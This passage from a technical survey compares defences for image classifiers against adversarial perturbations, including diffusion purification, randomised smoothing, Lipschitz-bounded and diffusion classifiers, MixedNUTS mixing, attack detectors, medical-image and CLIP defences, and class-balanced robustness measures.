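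Another way to combine the approaches is to train the purifier on attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes adding adversarial perturbations to the training of the diffusion model. Dou and colleagues list 55.76% for DiffPure with this training and 42.20% without it, although the two results use different classifier architectures. This training gives up part of purification's original appeal, since the purifier may now depend on the kind of attack it was trained on. The same applies to the TARO variant that learns from perturbations.

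### When purification is the right choice

A network that nobody can retrain usually has close to 0% robust accuracy, so even the 39.45% that DiffPure reaches with a majority vote is an improvement. A team that can retrain will normally get higher robust accuracy from adversarial training, at least for small L-infinity perturbations, where networks of similar size reach about 70% with a single forward pass.

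The classifier also has to recognise the purified images, so the features that separate the classes must survive denoising. In tests by Dou and colleagues, DiffPure had 93.90% clean accuracy on SVHN's house numbers but only 45.23% on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary network of the same architecture reaches about 81%. Large digits remain legible after some redrawing, but denoising may erase the details that distinguish a beaver from an otter. Newer purifiers lose less accuracy, and the fine-tuned AMRM-Pure reached 69.87% on CIFAR-100.

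Purification can help even without an attacker if cameras or transmission add noise. Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions. TARO raised accuracy from 45.6% to 92.0% on images with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 93.8% to 91.3% on images with changed brightness.

Purification is too slow for some uses, such as recognising a stop sign from a moving car, though a moderation queue can tolerate a delay of a few seconds. Dou and colleagues measured 12.39 seconds for DiffPure to process 32 CIFAR-10 images on one A40 graphics card, and 81.54 seconds for 32 ImageNet images. At those rates, a service that classifies a million images a day would need about five cards for CIFAR-sized images and 30 for ImageNet-sized ones. Taking a majority vote over ten purified copies of each image would require about ten times as many cards and ten times the processing time.

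Small or unusual datasets carry a further risk, because a diffusion model pulls each image towards its training data. If it was trained on only a few hundred scans, or mostly on photographs of everyday objects, it may remove a rare lesion as if it were noise. The classifier would then confidently misclassify a clean image.

Before running any attacks, a team can check whether purification lowers accuracy on clean images. This involves purifying clean validation images at several noise levels and with several random seeds, then comparing the accuracy for each class with that on the untouched images. Average accuracy can hide a drop in a rare class, which contributes little to the average. It also helps to have a domain expert look at the images whose predicted labels changed, to see whether the purifier removed evidence of the class or only altered the style.

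## Changing how the classifier decides

Stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered the robust accuracy of purifiers. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, avoids this problem because its proof covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including those from future attacks.

### Certificates from noisy votes

Certifying one image takes four steps:

1. Choose a noise strength $\sigma$ and make $N$ copies of the image, adding fresh Gaussian noise to each.
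2. Classify every copy and count the votes. Call the winning class A and the runner-up B.
3. Use the counts to compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability that a noisy copy gets label A, and an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability for B.
4. Compute the certified L2 radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The inverse-normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 1.28 and 0.1 into about −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No perturbation with an L2 length below 0.64 can change the winner of the vote.

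The formula follows from a result by Salman and co-authors, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) restate in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud. The converted probability of any class can therefore change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. In the example, A starts at 1.28 and B at −1.28. Each unit of distance can lower A by 2 and raise B by 2, so the gap of 2.56 cannot close until the attacker has moved the image by 2.56 / 4 = 0.64.

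This argument does not depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size. But the number of copies limits the radius. If all the copies get the same label and the user accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the largest possible radius is 2.46$\sigma$ for 1,000 copies, 3.20$\sigma$ for 10,000 and 3.81$\sigma$ for 100,000. Going beyond 100,000 copies adds little, and a larger radius needs more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

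### What an L2 certificate covers

A small L2 certificate may offer little protection from an L-infinity attacker, who can change every pixel. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a change with an L2 length of up to 1.74, well beyond the certified radius of 0.64. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each one by only 4/255 produces an L2 length of 6.09.

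An L2 radius fully covers an L-infinity budget equal to the radius divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. The radius of 0.64 covers about 2.9/255 on the small image and 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step, on the large one. Covering 4/255 on the large image would require a $\sigma$ of at least 1.6, even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label. The typical noise on each pixel would then exceed the whole range from black to white.

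Large images can tolerate more noise, though only if the classifier does not need fine texture. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 image leaves a 32 × 32 image with a seventh of the noise. A classifier that needs only this coarse detail could use a $\sigma$ seven times as large, and its certified radii would grow by the same factor as the perturbations.

### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers make poor base classifiers because they were not trained on such noisy images. The original remedy was to train a new network on noisy copies. Denoised smoothing instead uses an existing network and passes each copy through a denoiser before the network votes on it.

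This resembles diffusion purification, but the vote gives it a guarantee. The proof treats the denoiser and the network as a single base classifier, so it still holds if an attacker can manipulate the denoiser's output. The table shows the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 for several kinds of smoothing. The clean accuracy beside each figure is for the noise level used at that radius.

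| Base classifier | Certified at L2 0.25 | Clean accuracy | Certified at L2 1.0 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 65.0% |
| Network trained to enlarge its certified radius (MACER) | 71.0% | 81.0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Early denoiser and ordinary network | 56.0% | 72.0% | 19.0% | 44.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary network | 73.8% | 88.0% | 31.0% | 74.2% |
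| Repeated diffusion denoising (DensePure) | 76.6% | 87.6% | 37.4% | 73.6% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 91.2% | 38.2% | 77.3% |

Clean accuracy is lower at the larger of the two radii because certifying it requires more noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$, even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the certified radius is only 0.95.

The early denoiser did worse than training on noisy images, but diffusion models later did better than such training at the small radius. However, the two systems that pair a diffusion denoiser with an ordinary network also used extra data from ImageNet. At a radius of 1.0, MACER has about the same certified accuracy as the best diffusion methods, but lower clean accuracy. A team that can retrain its network and mainly cares about large perturbations may therefore not need a diffusion model.

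### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Sampling thousands of copies is too slow for many systems. Lipschitz-bounded networks can give a certificate in a single forward pass. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

for every image $x$ and every change $\delta$. Engineers can enforce $L = 1$ by building the network from layers that never increase distances, such as rotations. The class scores of the whole network then move by no more than the image does. The most harmful movement of length 1 lowers the top score by about 0.71 and raises the runner-up by the same amount, so the certified radius is the gap between the two scores divided by $\sqrt2$. If the scores are 2.0 for "cat" and 1.3 for "dog", the radius is 0.7 / 1.41, or about 0.5. Because there is no sampling, there is no small chance of a false certificate either.

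The drawback is that $L$ describes the greatest sensitivity anywhere, while the network may be much less sensitive near a given image. Chen and colleagues found this problem with a diffusion classifier, which uses a generative model to choose the label. Their Lipschitz bound for it cannot certify a radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was only 0.156. Smoothing gave larger certificates because it uses the votes at each image.

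Constraining the layers also restricts what the network can learn. Lipschitz-bounded networks suit tasks that need both a guarantee and a fast answer, but Prach and Lampert's results suggest that they may certify too few images when the training set is small.

Other certified networks compute bounds on their outputs that hold for every perturbation within an L-infinity budget. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, cites a 2020 network with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The leading adversarially trained network has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, as measured by attacks. The smoothed diffusion classifier in the table nearly matches the 2020 network at 4/255. Its certified accuracy of 38.2% at an L2 radius of 1.0 also holds there, because that radius covers an L-infinity budget of 4.6/255 on images this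 small.

### Diffusion classifiers

Unlike an ordinary classifier, which learns to separate the classes, a generative classifier learns what each class looks like and picks the class that best explains the image. A diffusion classifier does this with a class-conditional diffusion model, which can remove noise from an image on the assumption that it shows a particular class, such as a cat or a dog.

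The classifier adds noise to the image at many levels. For each class $y$, the model tries to recover the original as a member of that class, and the classifier adds up the weighted errors:

$$E_y(x) = \frac{1}{DT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_t, \sigma_t, y) - x\rVert^2, \qquad p(y\mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{-E_k(x)}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise of strength $\sigma_t$, $h$ is the model's reconstruction, $w_t$ is the weight of each noise level and $D$ is the number of pixel values. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and their total errors are 1.2 and 2.2, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. The errors stand in for the likelihood of the image under each class, which is too hard to compute exactly. The formula assumes that all classes are equally common, so a team with a rare class can correct for this by multiplying each class's term by that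 class's real frequency.

This classifier is designed for clean images, but smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies. Chen and colleagues therefore derived versions for noisy images. The best one denoises each copy once, adds more noise, and finds the class label with which the model reconstructs the denoised copy most accurately. It uses one existing diffusion model, with no adversarial training or extra data.

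On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 82.2% at an L2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. The new derivation made a large difference, since purifying each noisy copy and passing it to a standard diffusion classifier gave 68.8% at 0.25 and 41.2% at 0.75. The test covered 512 images, so the sampling error is three to four points either way. At a budget of 0.5, the 20 adversarially trained networks in *VanillaBench* average 76.36% under AutoAttack, only about six points above the certified figure, and the best reaches 87.28%.

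The certificates require a huge amount of computation. The number of network evaluations for one image is

$$N \times T' \times K$$

where $N$ is the number of noisy copies, $T'$ the number of noise levels for each copy and $K$ the number of classes. With 10,000 copies, 100 noise levels and ten classes, this comes to 10 million evaluations. The 82.2% result used 1,000 noise levels, or 100 million evaluations. (Chen and colleagues put both numbers ten times higher, which doesn't match their own formula.) A card that runs 1,000 evaluations per second would need almost three hours per image for the smaller number and more than a day for the larger one. For a task with 100 classes, both times would be ten times as long.

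Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The first uses the same noisy samples for every class, so that differences in the errors reflect the class label rather than random variation in the noise. Eight noise levels then gave about the same accuracy as many more. The second rules out unlikely classes after a rough comparison and spends the remaining evaluations on the rest. Chen and colleagues report that the computation fell by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet, with no loss of certified robustness.

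On ImageNet, they reduced the images to 64 × 64 pixels because they had no class-conditional model for larger ones. Certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 37.5% for a diffusion denoiser and an ordinary network. But clean accuracy was only 54.4%, and at this image size a radius of 0.25 covers an L-infinity budget of 0.6/255.

A certified diffusion classifier makes most sense for a task with few classes, small images and a good generator for every class. It suits offline work, such as checking a few hundred disputed images, better than a live service. If good generators aren't available, a team that needs a guarantee can train an ordinary network on noisy images and apply randomised smoothing to it.

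### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Certificates are of little use to a service that cannot accept a loss of clean accuracy. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, can recover some of the lost accuracy. Combining several robust networks usually brings only small gains, because a perturbation that fools one often fools the others. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead combines a robust network with an ordinary one that is more accurate on clean images.

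Their method builds on a weighted average of the two networks' class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ord}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Undefended networks are often extremely confident in their mistakes under attack. MixedNUTS therefore discards the ordinary network's confidence and gives the full weight of $1-\alpha$ to that network's top class. The robust network can change the result only if its probability for its own top class is at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than its probability for the ordinary network's top class. With $\alpha = 0.6$, this margin is about 0.67.

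Suppose someone submits an unaltered photograph of a beaver. The robust network gives 45% to "otter" and 40% to "beaver", while the ordinary network answers "beaver". The mixture gives "beaver" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 and "otter" 0.27, so the ordinary network has corrected the robust network's mistake. Now suppose an attacker alters the photograph and the ordinary network answers "otter". If the robust network gives "beaver" 85% and "otter" 10%, the mixture gives them 0.51 and 0.46 and is still right. But if the attack also changes the robust network's probabilities to 70% and 20%, the mixture gives "beaver" 0.42 and "otter" 0.52 and is wrong, although the robust network alone would have been correct.

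The mixture works well only if the robust network is much more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in a range of robust networks and strengthened it by transforming the robust network's scores $z$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$M(z) = s\,|u|^{p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(u), \qquad u = \mathrm{Clamp}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z) + c\big)$$

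LN rescales the scores for each image to mean zero and variance one. The clamp pushes low scores towards zero, and a power $p$ above 1 then stretches large scores more than small ones. Confidence rises when one class scores well above the rest and falls when the top scores are close, but the ranking of the classes stays almost the same.

Tuning the mixture doesn't require retraining either network. The engineer attacks the robust network on a small set of images, decides how many of that network's correct answers under attack the mixture must preserve, and searches for the best values of $s$, $p$, $c$ and $\alpha$. In the experiments, attacking 1,000 images on one graphics card took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet. The search over 512 combinations took less than ten seconds on a laptop, so a team can quickly shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy.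 With TRADES, the same adjustment requires training a new network.

On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, MixedNUTS had 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. That is about 1.9 points more clean accuracy and 1.4 points less robust accuracy than its robust network alone. The trade-off was better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose by 7.86 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87. On ImageNet, in relative terms, the clean error rate fell by 12% and the robust error rate rose by 3%. Bai and colleagues attacked the mixture with versions of AutoAttack they had adapted to it.

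MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy 4.31 points below the 99.50% of the best ordinary network. *VanillaBench* reports this loss as 4.27 points, the smallest of any robust CIFAR-10 entry at this budget, but that figure belongs to an earlier mixing method from the same group, which has 95.23% clean accuracy. The earlier method has only 68.06% robust accuracy and needs an extra trained network to set the weights, so MixedNUTS is still the better choice.

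Mixing suits services where most images are clean and every point of clean accuracy matters. Running the second network added as little as 25% to the computation. However, the method needs a good robust network to begin with, so it can supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

### Detecting attacks and refusing to answer

A classifier can also reject an image and pass it to a person or a slower system. Some classifiers reject images when their confidence is low, while others rely on a separate detector that looks for signs of an attack. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* treats such anomaly detection as a different task from robust classification.

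Refusing an image seems easier than labelling it correctly, and it requires less separation between classes. Images of different classes must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart if the classifier has to label every image, but only $\epsilon$ apart if it can refuse the image halfway between them.

Tramèr proved that this factor of two is essentially all that refusal can gain, if computation is free. Call a detector robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every change up to $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or refuses. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$:

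1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the incoming one for any image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph of a cat by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search will find an accepted image, since the original photograph is within its range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original. Within that distance, the detector either labels an image "cat" or rejects it, so the accepted image must be labelled "cat".

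Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector for $\epsilon$ if it rejects every image for which it labels some other image within $\epsilon/2$ differently. But it also rejects clean images within $\epsilon/2$ of a decision boundary, so the detector's clean accuracy may be no higher than the original classifier's robust accuracy.

The theorem is a quick way to check whether a published detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For example, one paper claimed that its detector had at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers claimed a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks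 that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

### What the reduction leaves open

The search in step 2 is infeasible for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a practical detector that outperforms every practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that computation is the real obstacle, since adversarially trained networks already fit their training images perfectly and still fail on new ones. The reduction uses no additional training images, so a training set too small for any classifier to be robust up to $\epsilon$ is also too small for any detector to be robust up to $2\epsilon$. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues therefore limits detectors as well.

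The proof doesn't cover patch attacks, either. It adds two distances together, which is valid for L-infinity and L2 but not for the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. It also doesn't show that detectors are useless against attackers who don't know about them, because it concerns the worst possible change.

The factor of two can be valuable. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 networks trained without outside images had about 66% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 79% at 4/255. An ideal detector built from the best network at 4/255 would therefore have about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, rather than 66%.

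With certified classifiers, a team can build such a detector by refusing every image whose certificate is too small. Tramèr's argument applies to the smoothed diffusion classifier, which certifies 82.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.25. If the classifier refuses any incoming image without a certificate of at least 0.25, no attack up to 0.5 can produce a wrong label for those 82.2% of images. Without refusal, the guarantee at 0.5 covers 70.7%. However, the system also refuses the 9% of clean images that it would have labelled correctly but cannot certify at 0.25, and it must compute a certificate for every incoming image.

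### Training a detector on attacks

If adversarial training helps classifiers, it might also help detectors. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) tried this in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* with RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones.

The detector was trained on ordinary PGD attacks and then on attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Raising both losses together can fail, because a step that fools the classifier may make the detector more likely to flag the image. Orthogonal PGD raises one loss at a time and removes the part of each step that lies along the other loss's gradient.

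Lapid and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Before RADAR, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD but only 0.13 on CIFAR-10 against orthogonal PGD, so they usually scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. After RADAR, the average was 0.98. On house-number images and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from about zero to 0.99.

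Other results suggest that the attacks were too weak. RADAR's robust accuracy was 99.2% at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and 99.8% at 8/255. An attacker with the larger budget can always make the smaller change, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The detector was trained on attacks at 16/255, so it may detect large perturbations more easily. Lapid and colleagues took it as a sign of robustness that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps, but gradient masking could have the same effect.

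Tramèr's test gives another reason to doubt RADAR's result at 8/255. Allowing for 5% false alarms, 0.2% missed attacks and up to 8% ordinary mistakes, that result implies a classifier with about 87% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in 2021 reached 79%, although classifiers have improved since then. Before anyone relies on RADAR, it needs testing against an attack designed to find small, inconspicuous changes.

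### Handling refused images

Detection is useful only if someone can deal with the refused images. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a service that receives a million clean images a day would refuse 50,000 of them. If attackers also send 100 images a day and the detector catches all of them, only about one refused image in 500 is an attack. Reviewers who see so few attacks may start approving images without looking closely. At the same rate, a clinic that reads 200 scans a day would have about ten false alarms, which a radiologist could check.

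Refusal also has to be safe. A bank can ask a customer to photograph a cheque again, but a car approaching a stop sign cannot wait for a person to step in. An attacker may even want refusals, for instance to keep a face-recognition gate closed or to overload a moderation team. Measures of robust accuracy with detection count those refusals as successes for the defender.

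## Scarce, imbalanced and specialised image data

Most of the robust accuracies reported so far come from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which show everyday subjects and have plenty of labelled images in every class. A hospital, a satellite operator or a carmaker may have very different data. There is little direct evidence for such cases, because studies on specialised images usually test only one or two kinds of defence, and hardly any compare adversarial training, purification and a classifier-level defence on the same small data set. Choosing a defence for such data therefore requires some extrapolation.

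### Starting from a robust network

Engineers with few images normally use transfer learning. They take a network already trained on a large image set, replace its last layer with one for their own classes, and train it briefly on their own images. This saves data and computation, but adversarial training needs more of both than ordinary training. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) warns that the large networks robustness seems to require may badly overfit a small data set.

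One solution is to start from a network that is already robust. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) concludes that robust pretraining is necessary for robustness on the new task, and recommends fine-tuning in two stages:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and train only a new last layer, using attacked versions of the task's images.
2. Starting from that layer, continue adversarial training on the whole network or on a small set of added weights.

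The first stage needs little data because it trains only the last layer, which for a four-class ResNet-18 has 2,052 of the network's about 11 million parameters. It also gives the second stage a sensible starting point. If the second stage started with a random last layer, its early updates would be large and mostly arbitrary, and could damage the pretrained network's robust features.

If a team has a few hundred labelled images and can retrain its classifier, starting from an adversarially pretrained network is probably the best first attempt. This recommendation is partly an inference, because features learned from everyday photographs may not suit scans or satellite images. The team should check that the network was pretrained to resist attacks with the norm and budget in the team's own threat model.

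### Retinal scans with few labels

Unlabelled images are often easier to get than labelled ones, particularly in medicine, where labelling takes a specialist's time. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (Li, Pan and Zhu, 2020) uses both kinds to classify optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. The four classes are normal and three kinds of disease or damage. The training set had 4,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled scans, and the test set had another 1,000 scans.

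Their semi-supervised adversarial training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

Both terms measure the loss on attacked scans. The first uses labels supplied by specialists, while the second uses the labels the network predicts for the clean scans, so the network is trained to keep those predictions under attack. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 and started from a ResNet-18 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining.

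Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), the network had 86.4% accuracy, compared with 42% for plain adversarial training and 11.5% for ordinary training. The study's error counts imply clean accuracy between 91% and 94% for all three.

A gain of 44 points is surprisingly large for 1,000 extra scans without labels. Some of it may come from the weight of 5 on the second term, which emphasises attacked scans more than plain adversarial training does. Repeating the experiment with the same weight but no extra scans would separate the two effects. The training attack was a single gradient step, so the network may have learned to resist only weak attacks. When the budget doubled to 0.01, robust accuracy fell to 17.5%. The full data set has about 18 scans per patient, and Li and colleagues don't report keeping each patient's scans together when splitting the data into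 training and test sets. If some patients appear in both, accuracy on new patients could be lower than reported.

### Detecting attacks on medical images

Li and colleagues also added a detector that learns how the network's internal features are distributed for clean scans and rejects any scan whose features are too unusual. Its training uses no attacked scans, so it doesn't depend on a particular attack.

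The detector was judged by how far it reduced the total number of misclassified clean scans, rejected clean scans, and attacked scans that it accepted and the classifier got wrong. At the smaller budget, it reduced this total from 223 to 215 per 1,000 clean scans and their 1,000 attacked versions, so it caught only eight more harmful attacks than the number of correctly classified clean scans it rejected. The detector was most useful at the larger budget, where the classifier was weakest, and reduced the total from 912 to 450.

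Simple attacks on medical images can be unusually easy to detect. Earlier work by Ma and co-authors, summarised by Li and colleagues, identified attacked scans from the density of their features. One explanation is that an attack usually changes the whole image, while the signs of disease may occupy only a small part of it. The features of two scans with different diagnoses can then be more alike than those of a scan and its attacked copy.

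That advantage depends on what the attacker is trying to do. An ordinary attack only has to change the diagnosis, so it may produce unusual features. An attacker who knows about the detector can also require the features to stay close to those of clean scans. Li and colleagues don't report testing this kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, detectors that worked perfectly against ordinary PGD failed against an attack on the classifier and detector together, and the explanation above gives no reason to expect medical detectors to be safer. A clinic can use such a detector to flag simple attacks and faulty scans, but shouldn't rely on it against an informed attacker.

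### How CLIP labels an image

Projects with no labelled images can use CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together.

To classify an image, the user writes a phrase $t_c$ for each class, such as "a photo of a beaver". CLIP chooses the phrase whose embedding points in the direction closest to that of the image:

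$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t_c)\rVert}$$

Here $f$ is the image network and $g$ the text network. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the image embedding points at 40 degrees, and the text embeddings for "beaver" and "otter" point at 30 and 60. The cosines are 0.985 and 0.940, so CLIP classifies the image as "beaver". An attack that turns the image embedding slightly more than 5 degrees towards "otter" changes the prediction.

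Very small changes to the pixels can make an undefended model misclassify most images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that undefended CLIP's average accuracy over 16 data sets fell from 61.51% on clean images to 2.70% under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

### Three ways to defend CLIP

Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, divide the defences into three groups.

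Training-time defences mostly fine-tune the image network on attacked images. TeCoA, the first of them, pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the text embedding of its true class. PMG-AFT does the same but also keeps the network close to the original CLIP. FARE needs no labels because it trains the network to give an attacked image the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image. A lighter approach keeps the network fixed and learns a more robust text prompt.

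Test-time adaptation adjusts part of the model for each incoming image. R-TPT creates several altered copies of the image, tunes the text prompt to make the prediction for each copy more confident, and gives more weight to the copies it scores as reliable. TAPT tunes prompts for both the image and text networks.

Training-free defences modify the image or its embedding and leave the model unchanged. COLA, for example, maps the image's embedding into the space spanned by the class texts, on the assumption that an attack has moved it out of that space.

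Test-time counterattacks (TTC), another training-free method, starts from the observation that attacked images are "falsely stable". A little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. TTC works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length.
2. If it moves by at least 20%, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
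3. Otherwise, use gradient steps to push the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, while keeping the change to the image within 4/255.
4. Take a weighted average of the changes from all the steps, add it to the image and classify the result.

The table gives results from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* at an attack budget of 1/255. TTE, the simplest defence in the table, averages CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image. The satellite images come from EuroSAT, a dataset covering ten types of land use.

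| Defence | Does the attacker know about it? | Clean, 16 data sets | Robust, 16 data sets | Clean, satellite | Robust, satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.51% | 2.70% | 42.59% | 0.03% |
| TeCoA | Yes | 40.25% | 26.54% | 16.58% | 11.96% |
| PMG-AFT | Yes | 42.30% | 28.76% | 18.53% | 12.60% |
| FARE | Yes | 51.02% | 20.00% | 21.88% | 10.67% |
| TTE | No | 61.79% | 33.28% | 44.38% | 6.91% |
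| TTC | No | 59.75% | 39.17% | 53.24% | 12.19% |

The second column makes the comparison unequal. The attacker has the weights of the deployed network, and so knows the whole defence if that network was fine-tuned. With TTE and TTC, the attacker knows CLIP but not the step that protects it.

Fu and Zhang compare methods in the same way. On their nine data sets, COLA averages 46.2% robust accuracy, compared with 23.2% for the best fine-tuned network, and they conclude that training-free defences have the greater potential. But they report no attack designed specifically to defeat any of those defences. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which reports an average gain of 52.41 points over undefended CLIP, explicitly assumes that attackers are unaware of the defence.

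A larger perturbation budget weakens the defence even when the attacker is unaware of it. At 4/255, TTC's average robust accuracy falls to 20.63%, even with five gradient steps instead of two. The extra steps also reduce clean accuracy on ImageNet to 34.00%, compared with 59.69% for undefended CLIP. A user who doesn't know how strong an attack will be therefore has no good way to choose the number of steps. TTE does worse, and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that its robust accuracy is close to zero at 16/255.

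### CLIP defences under informed attacks

CLIPure, a defence that purifies an image's embedding instead of its pixels, is the clearest example of what an informed attack can do. Its simpler version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the embedding towards that of the uninformative phrase "a photo of a." before comparing it with the classes. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) reported 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *CLIPure*, but Wesego and Rooshenas later reduced this to zero by correcting the gradient.

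Zhang and colleagues have since published a correction that confirms the error, but the abstract still contains the original 91.1%. Under Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, CLIPure-Cos has only 3.32% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A second version, which uses a diffusion model, averages 59.89% over 13 data sets under the same attack but falls to 0.1% under BPDA.

In the original results on photographs of cars, the diffusion version seemed slightly more robust at 4/255 than at 2/255, which is impossible if the attacks work properly. Zhang and colleagues first put this down to randomness.

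The TTC paper describes an informed attack that approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step, but gives no results for it. The evidence for fine-tuning is firmer because a fine-tuned model has no separate defence step for an attack to overlook. Zhang and colleagues report tests on a stronger version of CLIP, in which FARE averaged 61.1% clean accuracy over 13 data sets, 45.9% under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 32.4% at 4/255. TeCoA had 54.2%, 42.3% and 31.9%. Undefended CLIP had 73.1% clean accuracy and 0% under either attack.

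But these averages depend heavily on familiar subjects. FARE kept 74.4% accuracy at 4/255 on STL-10, a set of ordinary animals and vehicles. On satellite images, it reduced clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning CLIP on everyday photographs seems to remove much of its ability to recognise unusual ones. A team with some labelled satellite images could adversarially fine-tune on those instead, though the results above don't show how many it would need.

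CLIP may also be the wrong starting point. On PCAM, a set of microscope images labelled tumour or no tumour, undefended CLIP has 52.02% clean accuracy, about the same as random guessing. TTC raises robust accuracy from 0.08% to 52.85%, which is also close to chance. CLIP's clean accuracy on the task is therefore worth measuring before testing any defence.

### Rare classes

Average accuracy can also mislead when some classes have far fewer images than others. Suppose a test set contains 950 healthy scans and 50 with a rare lesion. Under attack, a classifier gets 570 of the healthy scans right but only one of the lesions. Its robust accuracy is 57.1%, but it misses 98% of the lesions. A program that labels every image "healthy" would have a robust accuracy of 95% against any attack.

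The remedy is to compute robust accuracy for each class and then average the classes equally. This gives 31% for the classifier and 50% for the program that always answers "healthy", so the individual class figures are still needed alongside the average. *TAET* (2025) proposes such a measure, called "Balanced Robustness", because studies of imbalanced data still mostly report ordinary accuracy. Class figures are also uncertain when there are few test images. If a classifier fails on all 20 attacked images of a rare class, its true robust accuracy on that class could still be as high as 14%.

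Long-tailed data has a few common classes and many rare ones. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021), which describes itself as the first study of robustness on such data, combined adversarial training with several ways of giving rare classes more influence. Clean accuracy was fairly easy to improve, but some of the apparent gains in robust accuracy were due to testing with unreliable attacks. The study's own method, RoBal, adjusts the boundaries between classes during both training and prediction.

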